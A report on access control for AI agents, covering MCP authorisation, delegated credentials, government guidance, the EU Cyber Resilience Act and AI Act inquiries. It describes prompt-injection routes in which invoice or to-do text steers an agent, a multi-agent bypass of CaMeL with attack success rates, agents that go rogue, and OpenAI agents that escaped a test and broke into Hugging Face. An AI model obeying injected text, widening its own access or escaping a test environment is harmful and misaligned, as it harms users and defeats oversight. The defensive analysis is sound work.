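AI can label tools by what they do, but people still need to check the labels. Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5.5 label 3,264 tools as reading, writing or administering. The researchers reviewed a sample and refined the criteria. An independent person then labelled 150 of the tools and agreed with the final label for 82% of them. In 20 of the 27 disagreements, the person labelled a tool as administering when the final label was writing. If the person was right, a security rule based on the final labels would be too lenient on those tools.

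A correct rule can also be lost when one system passes it to another. In *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, a November survey of the field, Zhou and Zhang (2026) give an example similar to the invoice task. A user allows an agent to send one summary to one person, but the system turns this into a token that grants general permission to send mail. The mail service checks the token correctly but would still deliver any message to anyone. Zhou and Zhang want systems to verify that the software permits only what the user approved. They suggest describing each tool's possible effects in a form that software can check, and updating the description whenever the tool changes.

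### Requests with more than one meaning

"Last month's invoices" could mean invoices dated or received in November, and the firm may have two accountants. Zhou and Zhang distinguish between settling a choice within the user's permission and widening that permission. An agent can use the company directory to settle which address belongs to the accountant. But if an invoice contains a request to send a copy to someone else, following it would widen the permission, and only a person with the authority to approve that should be able to do so.

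The agent's choice of method also affects the access it needs. It could add up the invoices on the firm's own computer, or it could upload them to an outside service, which would require permission to share them even though the task itself doesn't. Zhou and Zhang recommend that agents first look for a good plan within their existing permissions and ask for more only if they can't find one.

Some requests can't be planned in advance. Costa and colleagues give the example of asking an agent to complete today's tasks in a to-do app. The agent has to read the list to know what to do, so a system that keeps such text away from the planner can't do the job. If the planner can read the list, anyone who can add an item can influence the agent's actions.

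### Agents that operate a screen

An agent that clicks buttons is harder to restrict than one that calls tools. A call to an email tool includes the recipient, but when an agent clicks "Send", the system has to find the recipient elsewhere on the page. Many sites also change the internal names of their buttons and fields between visits. Sharma and Grossman worked around this for Outlook Calendar without Microsoft's help, but a redesign could break their configuration. A mistake in the configuration could also block the wrong things or reveal too much.

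Zhou and Zhang describe an alternative called ceLLMate, which checks the requests that the browser sends to the website. Checking requests catches an action however the agent triggers it. Someone still has to work out which requests make up an action such as a purchase.

### Passing limited rights to a second agent

In a larger company, one agent might total the invoices and ask another to send the email. Peters-Gill and colleagues showed that dividing work this way can defeat CaMeL even if CaMeL protects every agent. The first agent treats invoice text as untrusted, but if it includes that text in its message to the second agent, the second treats the whole message as instructions from its user.

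Multi-CaMeL sends instructions and untrusted data through separate channels, so the second agent's planner sees only the instructions. In tests with five models, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent separately, and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. Protecting each agent separately stopped nearly all the attacks in this test, but an attacker who knows that untrusted data can still reach the second agent's planner could target that gap. Multi-CaMeL completed fewer tasks, although the loss was modest for the strongest models.

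When one agent delegates a task to another, the second agent also shouldn't receive more rights than the task needs. Researchers have designed credentials that an agent can narrow but not widen when it passes them on, but current standards for agent identity mostly rely on broad permissions.

Narrow credentials don't prevent two agents from exceeding a shared limit. If the manager allows one email and each of two agents may send one, the accountant could get two. Zhou and Zhang suggest a shared record in which an agent reserves the right to send before it acts. If the mail service then stops responding, the record should keep the email marked as possibly sent until someone confirms whether it was, because a retry could send a duplicate. The manager can withdraw permission in the meantime, which blocks a retry but can't recall an email already sent.

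## Government and industry rules for agent access and secure defaults

The manager in the invoice example can withdraw an agent's permission only if the mail service can distinguish the agent's requests from the manager's. Standards bodies and government agencies worked on this problem during 2026, but almost everything they have published about agents is voluntary. Some of the EU's rules on software security, however, are now law.

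### Giving an agent its own identity

When an agent logs in with the manager's password, the firm's systems can't distinguish it from the manager. To stop the agent, the firm has to change the password, which also cuts off the manager and any other program that uses it. If the log shows 400 emails sent at three in the morning, nobody can tell from it whether the manager, the agent or a thief sent them. OpenAI's investigators had a similar problem with the credential that many workloads shared.

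An agent with its own identity can prove which program it is, and the firm can record who is responsible for it. The manager then *delegates* to the agent by lending it part of the manager's access. OAuth, the standard that lets people connect one app to their account in another, has had a token format for this since 2020. The token names the manager as the person whose access is in use and the agent as the program using it. A service that checks both allows an action only if the manager has permission to do it and has lent that permission to the agent. An agent lent access only to invoices can't read the payroll, even though the manager can. If the manager changes jobs and loses access to the invoices, the agent loses it too.

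An agent can keep its delegated access for a while after a firm withdraws it. Many services check only a token's signature and expiry time, so they keep accepting a cancelled token until it expires. A one-hour token cancelled at a random moment works for another 30 minutes on average, and a ten-minute token for another five. A service can check every request with the issuer, which makes cancellation immediate but stops all work if the issuer goes down. The firm also has to cancel any *refresh token*, a longer-lived credential that an agent can exchange for new tokens, and any rights the agent has passed to other agents.

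A useful log entry records the agent, the person it was working for, the task, the permission it used and the result. The service should write the entry itself so that the agent can't edit it.

### One request under the Model Context Protocol

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024, is a common way of connecting agents to tools. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports more than 400 million downloads of MCP developer kits a month, four times the figure at the start of the year. Automated systems download such kits repeatedly, so this isn't a count of users. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) sets out the current authorisation rules, which date from 28 July.

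Suppose an online accounting service stores the firm's invoices and offers its tools through an MCP server. The manager asks an assistant app to total the November invoices.

1. The assistant asks the server for the invoices without a token. The server refuses, and tells the assistant where to find its authorisation details. It should also name the permission needed, called a *scope*, such as reading invoices.
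2. The assistant looks up which authorisation server issues tokens for the accounting service.
3. The assistant identifies itself. In the preferred method, its ID is a web address where its maker publishes a description of the app, and the authorisation server fetches that description.
4. The assistant opens a browser page where the manager logs in and approves the access. The request states that the token is for this accounting service.
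5. The browser brings back a one-time code. The assistant checks which authorisation server sent it, then exchanges the code for a token. It also has to present a secret that it created before the login, so the code alone is no use to a thief.
6. The assistant repeats its first request, this time with the token. The server confirms that the token is valid and meant for this service, then sends the invoices.

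The assistant never sees the manager's password. WorkOS (2026), which sells login software, describes the tokens as short-lived and tied to one server. The server must reject tokens meant for other services and must not pass tokens on. These rules limit the confused deputy problem, because a tool that receives a token can't use it to act for the manager elsewhere.

If the manager then asks the assistant to send a supplier a reminder, the server replies that the token lacks the required scope and names that scope. The assistant can ask the manager for a new token. The rules advise it to request its earlier scopes along with the new one, so that it doesn't lose access it may still need. After five different tasks, the assistant may hold five scopes when the current task needs one. Elastic least privilege is designed to prevent this build-up by making borrowed permissions expire and cost something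 to keep.

Some of the rules are also weaker than they look. Authorisation is optional in MCP. If a server requires it but doesn't name a scope, the assistant should request every scope on the server's published list. That list is supposed to be minimal, but the server's developer decides what goes on it. The check on who sent the one-time code works only if the authorisation server includes its name, which is recommended but not yet required.

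MCP servers that run on the user's own computer shouldn't follow this procedure. They take credentials from their environment, which on a developer's laptop may include any the developer has saved there. Many coding agents work this way, so the most careful part of the standard doesn't protect them.

Even a perfect implementation wouldn't solve the invoice problem, because the manager approves a kind of access, and the token can't show whether a request came from the manager's instructions or from a hostile invoice. Also, the ID in step 3 belongs to the app, so two agents in the same app look alike unless the app's maker adds something to distinguish them. The basic login procedure was already in place before the July changes, which the Agentic AI Foundation describes as refinements that clarify which systems trust each other.

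### What official bodies recommend

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has so far asked for views on agent identity but hasn't set rules. In February 2026 it published a draft, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and Artificial Intelligence Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a project to demonstrate how companies can apply existing identity standards to agents. The draft drew more than 600 formal responses, and one of its authors was due to present the next steps on 10 November (Galluzzo, 2026, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*). Twelve days after publishing the draft, NIST launched a wider AI Agent Standards Initiative, according to National Law Review's *NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026).

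NHI Mgmt Group's *NIST AI agent identity standards are redefining enterprise governance*, which draws on a WorkOS post, identifies delegation through a chain of agents as the main unsolved problem. If a manager's agent asks a second agent for help, and the second asks a third, a mail service that the third contacts must be able to check whose authority the third is using and whether each delegation narrowed that authority.

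Cyber security agencies have given more direct advice. On 1 May, the Australian Cyber Security Centre (ASD's ACSC) and five partner agencies in the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). *Five Eyes Agencies Issue Joint Guidance on Careful Adoption of Agentic AI* (2026) summarises the main recommendations, which are never to give agents broad or unrestricted access to sensitive data or critical systems, and to use them only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. The agencies also suggest that organisations consider whether they need an agent at all, since simplifying or dropping a repetitive process may be safer. CISA (2026) announced the guidance as advice, not an order.

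In December 2025, OWASP, a non-profit known for its lists of common web security flaws, published a Top 10 for Agentic Applications, which covers risks such as hijacked goals, misused tools, abused identities and agents that go rogue. OWASP adds a principle it calls *least agency*, which means giving an agent no more freedom to act on its own than the job requires. For example, an agent that can read only the November invoices has little access, but it has a lot of agency if it can also decide to pay them without asking.

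The agencies, OWASP and MCP broadly agree on least privilege. The agencies also limit the kinds of task agents should be given, OWASP limits agents' independence, and under MCP's developer guidance agents should request only the scopes they need. None of them explains how to work out those limits for a particular task, which was also the hardest part of systems such as AC4A and SEAgent.

These sources differ more on human approval. OWASP recommends it for actions with serious effects but warns that people may trust an agent too readily. Under MCP's authorisation rules, the user approves access once and the agent can then act many times. Anthropic's test, in which most people approved a dangerous command, suggests that approval works poorly as a routine step. The agencies' preference for low-risk tasks helps because it leaves fewer dangerous actions to approve.

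On logging, the agencies want organisations to keep "ongoing visibility and assurance" over their agents, and NIST's initiative includes common ways to audit them. In the survey Zorz reported, only about half of the organisations could do this for every agent action.

OWASP also recommends a way to disable a rogue agent and withdraw its credentials quickly. MCP's authorisation rules can help only with withdrawing credentials. An expired token keeps an agent out of one service, but the agent still runs and may have other credentials. To stop an agent, an organisation therefore needs to control the machine it runs on as well as its tokens.

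All of this guidance can lag behind what companies do. The agencies advised organisations to use agents only for low-risk tasks, yet many respondents to Zorz's survey would let an agent change a live system unchecked. A new version of MCP came out between NIST's draft and its November session. According to WorkOS, most published guides to MCP don't yet reflect a change in how apps identify themselves.

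The advice can be defended as a starting point. A&O Shearman's *CISA and ASD's ACSC publish joint guidance on securing agentic AI systems* says the agencies recommend a gradual approach that begins with lower-risk tasks. NHI Mgmt Group also thinks organisations can adapt their existing identity controls without waiting for NIST. Both points are fair, but a voluntary recommendation has little effect on a company that has already given its agents broad access. Few US public bodies can compel such a company to act, and CISA's patch deadlines apply only to civilian federal agencies.

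### The Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) binds companies that sell software or connected devices in the EU, wherever they are based. The Brussels Times' *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products* (2026) lists baby monitors, smartwatches, apps and computer programs among the products the act covers. The act doesn't cover websites that aren't part of such a product, so it wouldn't apply to the hospital website in earlier examples.

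The Act became law in December 2024 and applies in stages. Most of its rules start on 11 December 2027. From then on, a company that sells a baby monitor will have to meet four requirements directly relevant to AI-driven attacks.

- *Secure default settings.* Parents shouldn't have to change a setting to keep strangers from watching the video, and they must be able to reset the monitor to its original state.
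- *No known exploitable vulnerabilities at sale.* This includes flaws in code that the company took from others.
- *Security updates.* Where suitable, these install automatically unless the owner opts out. They are free and must continue for at least five years, or for the product's expected life if that is shorter.
- *A process for handling flaws.* The company must keep a list of the software components in the monitor, test it regularly and give people a way to report vulnerabilities.

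Breaking these rules can cost up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

The first requirement will probably apply to coding agents too, since programs like Claude Code are software that people install. The Act leaves the exact settings to the maker's assessment of the risks. A sandbox that is off by default could be hard to justify unless the maker can show that its other safeguards are good enough.

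AI makes the second requirement more demanding. The Act calls a vulnerability exploitable if an adversary could effectively use it under practical conditions. A maker in the position of PHP's developers could have argued in 2024 that its flaw wasn't exploitable, but not after the AI-assisted audits of August 2026. Cheap scans also increase the number of flaws a company knows about. This could tempt a company not to look for them, and the duty to test regularly is the main protection.

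### Reporting attacks within 24 hours

The EU Cyber Resilience Act's reporting rules have applied since 11 September 2026, including to products already on sale. A manufacturer must report a vulnerability in its product once it learns that attackers are exploiting it, and must also report severe security incidents. The European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page gives the deadlines.

| Report | Deadline |
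|---|---|
| Early warning | 24 hours after the maker becomes aware |
| Full notification | 72 hours after the maker becomes aware |
| Final report on a vulnerability | 14 days after a fix or other remedy is available |
| Final report on a severe incident | One month after the full notification |

If the baby monitor's maker gets reliable evidence of an attack at 9 a.m. on a Friday, its early warning is due by 9 a.m. on Saturday and its full notification by 9 a.m. on Monday. The maker submits each report once, through an online platform run by ENISA, the EU's cyber security agency. *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities* (Markovic, 2026) confirmed three days after the deadline that the platform was working.

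These reports go to ENISA and national response teams, although *CRA Reporting* (Brombach, 2026) describes them as public. The maker must separately tell affected users about the flaw and how to protect themselves.

The rules don't require makers to report the thousands of flaws that AI scans have found unless somebody exploits them. ENISA's *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026) specifies exploitation by "a malicious actor", which may not include an AI agent that nobody told to attack. OpenAI's agents used previously unknown flaws in July, before the rules applied. If this happened again, the maker of the affected software might have to decide whether the agent counted as malicious, though the maker could still have to report the event as a severe incident.

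While the EU was drafting the Act, security experts objected that early reports would give governments a collection of unpatched flaws, which spies could use or thieves could steal. The final rules partly address this by letting the national team that receives a report delay sharing it with other countries in exceptional cases, and ENISA says the platform has measures to protect confidentiality. But the reports are still worth stealing even when fewer countries receive them, and AI makes even a rough description of a flaw more useful to a thief.

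### Can small makers comply?

Marrs (2026), in *The EU Cyber Resilience Act Starts Today*, asks whether businesses can report an attack within 24 hours. A large company has staff on call at weekends, but a firm of five people may not. But the early warning can be brief, and the 24 hours start only when the firm becomes aware of the attack. The Act also exempts small firms from fines for missing the 24-hour deadline, though not for missing later deadlines. The Commission has published practical guidance for businesses of all sizes (European Commission, *Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation*).

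Volunteers who publish open-source code without selling it are outside the Act. Foundations and similar bodies that support open-source projects have lighter duties, and authorities can't fine them. A company that builds an open-source library into its product is responsible for the result. If it finds a flaw in the library, it must tell the maintainers and share any fix it has written. For a project like curl, this could bring even more reports, but some should come with a fix, which would make them better than many of the reports its maintainers received in 2026.

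A harder problem for small firms is knowing what counts as compliance. The Act sets goals such as secure default settings, and European standards are supposed to spell them out in detail. In July the Commission proposed giving the standards' writers two more months for the documents due in 2026, according to cyberresilienceact.eu's *The Commission's Draft Amendment Pushes the CRA's 2026 Harmonised-Standard Deadlines Back* (2026). The proposal would not change the Act's own deadlines. The first standard came out on 18 November (European Commission, *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act*), less than 13 months before the main rules begin. Manufacturers can start from their own reading of the law and correct it later, but doing the work twice is harder for small ones to afford than for large ones.

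Since 2 August 2026, an amendment has aligned the cyber security requirement in the EU's AI Act with the Cyber Resilience Act (CRA), according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation aligning AI Act cybersecurity requirement*. This should reduce duplicate work for companies whose products fall under both laws.

### Does the AI Act cover a test that escapes?

The European Commission's inquiries into the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents are based on the AI Act, a separate EU law. Since August 2025, the Act has required companies that offer the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce large-scale risks, test their models, report serious incidents and keep the models secure (Nemko, *EU AI Act enforcement starts with AI lab security requests*). On 2 August 2026, the Commission gained the power to investigate, order changes and impose fines (Soares, 2026, *Brussels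 Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*), a few weeks after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Detailed rules for its proceedings followed on 10 August (Future of Life Institute, *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*).

Both companies had voluntarily given documents to the Commission's AI Office, which found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information. The first such requests went to makers of the most advanced models around the world and covered, among other topics, whether models run in environments they can't break out of, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). On 9 October the Commission called a special meeting of its scientific advisers about incidents in which companies lost control of models (European Commission, *AI scientific panel*). The advisers were worried that many incidents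 go unreported, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises reporting by Euronews.

The companies may have a strong defence, because the Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market or into service. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to such work. He thinks it is a stretch to say that an agent was put into service because it escaped from a test.

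An unnamed Commission official replied that the Commission won't enforce the Act during the testing phase, but can do so once a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. Euronews reports that the Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory. The comparison is a good argument for having a rule, but the exemption depends on whether the company has released the model, and an escape doesn't obviously count as a release. The exemption doesn't cover "testing in real world conditions", but the Act defines this as a planned trial of a system for its intended purpose, which doesn't fit an accidental attack on another company.

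The Commission has a better argument based on the duties of companies that already sell powerful models. The Act requires these companies to manage risks from developing their models as well as from selling them. It also requires them to test their models by attacking them, and it would be strange to require such tests without requiring companies to run them safely. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, cites a Bloomberg report that officials could treat the incidents as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, which is close to this argument. No court has yet decided whether the exemption for testing overrides the duty to manage risks from development.

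Even under a broad exemption, the AI Act requires research to comply with the rest of EU law. Bot Mutiny also lists two cases in the US. In October, the Federal Trade Commission demanded that both companies hand over documents about safety incidents, and a legal non-profit sued OpenAI under California's computer crime law. OpenAI calls the lawsuit completely without merit.

By 6 December the Commission had not opened formal proceedings under the AI Act. Its spokesperson said it was still assessing the companies' replies. Bloomberg's sources expected a decision in December or January. A fine could reach 3% of a company's yearly sales.
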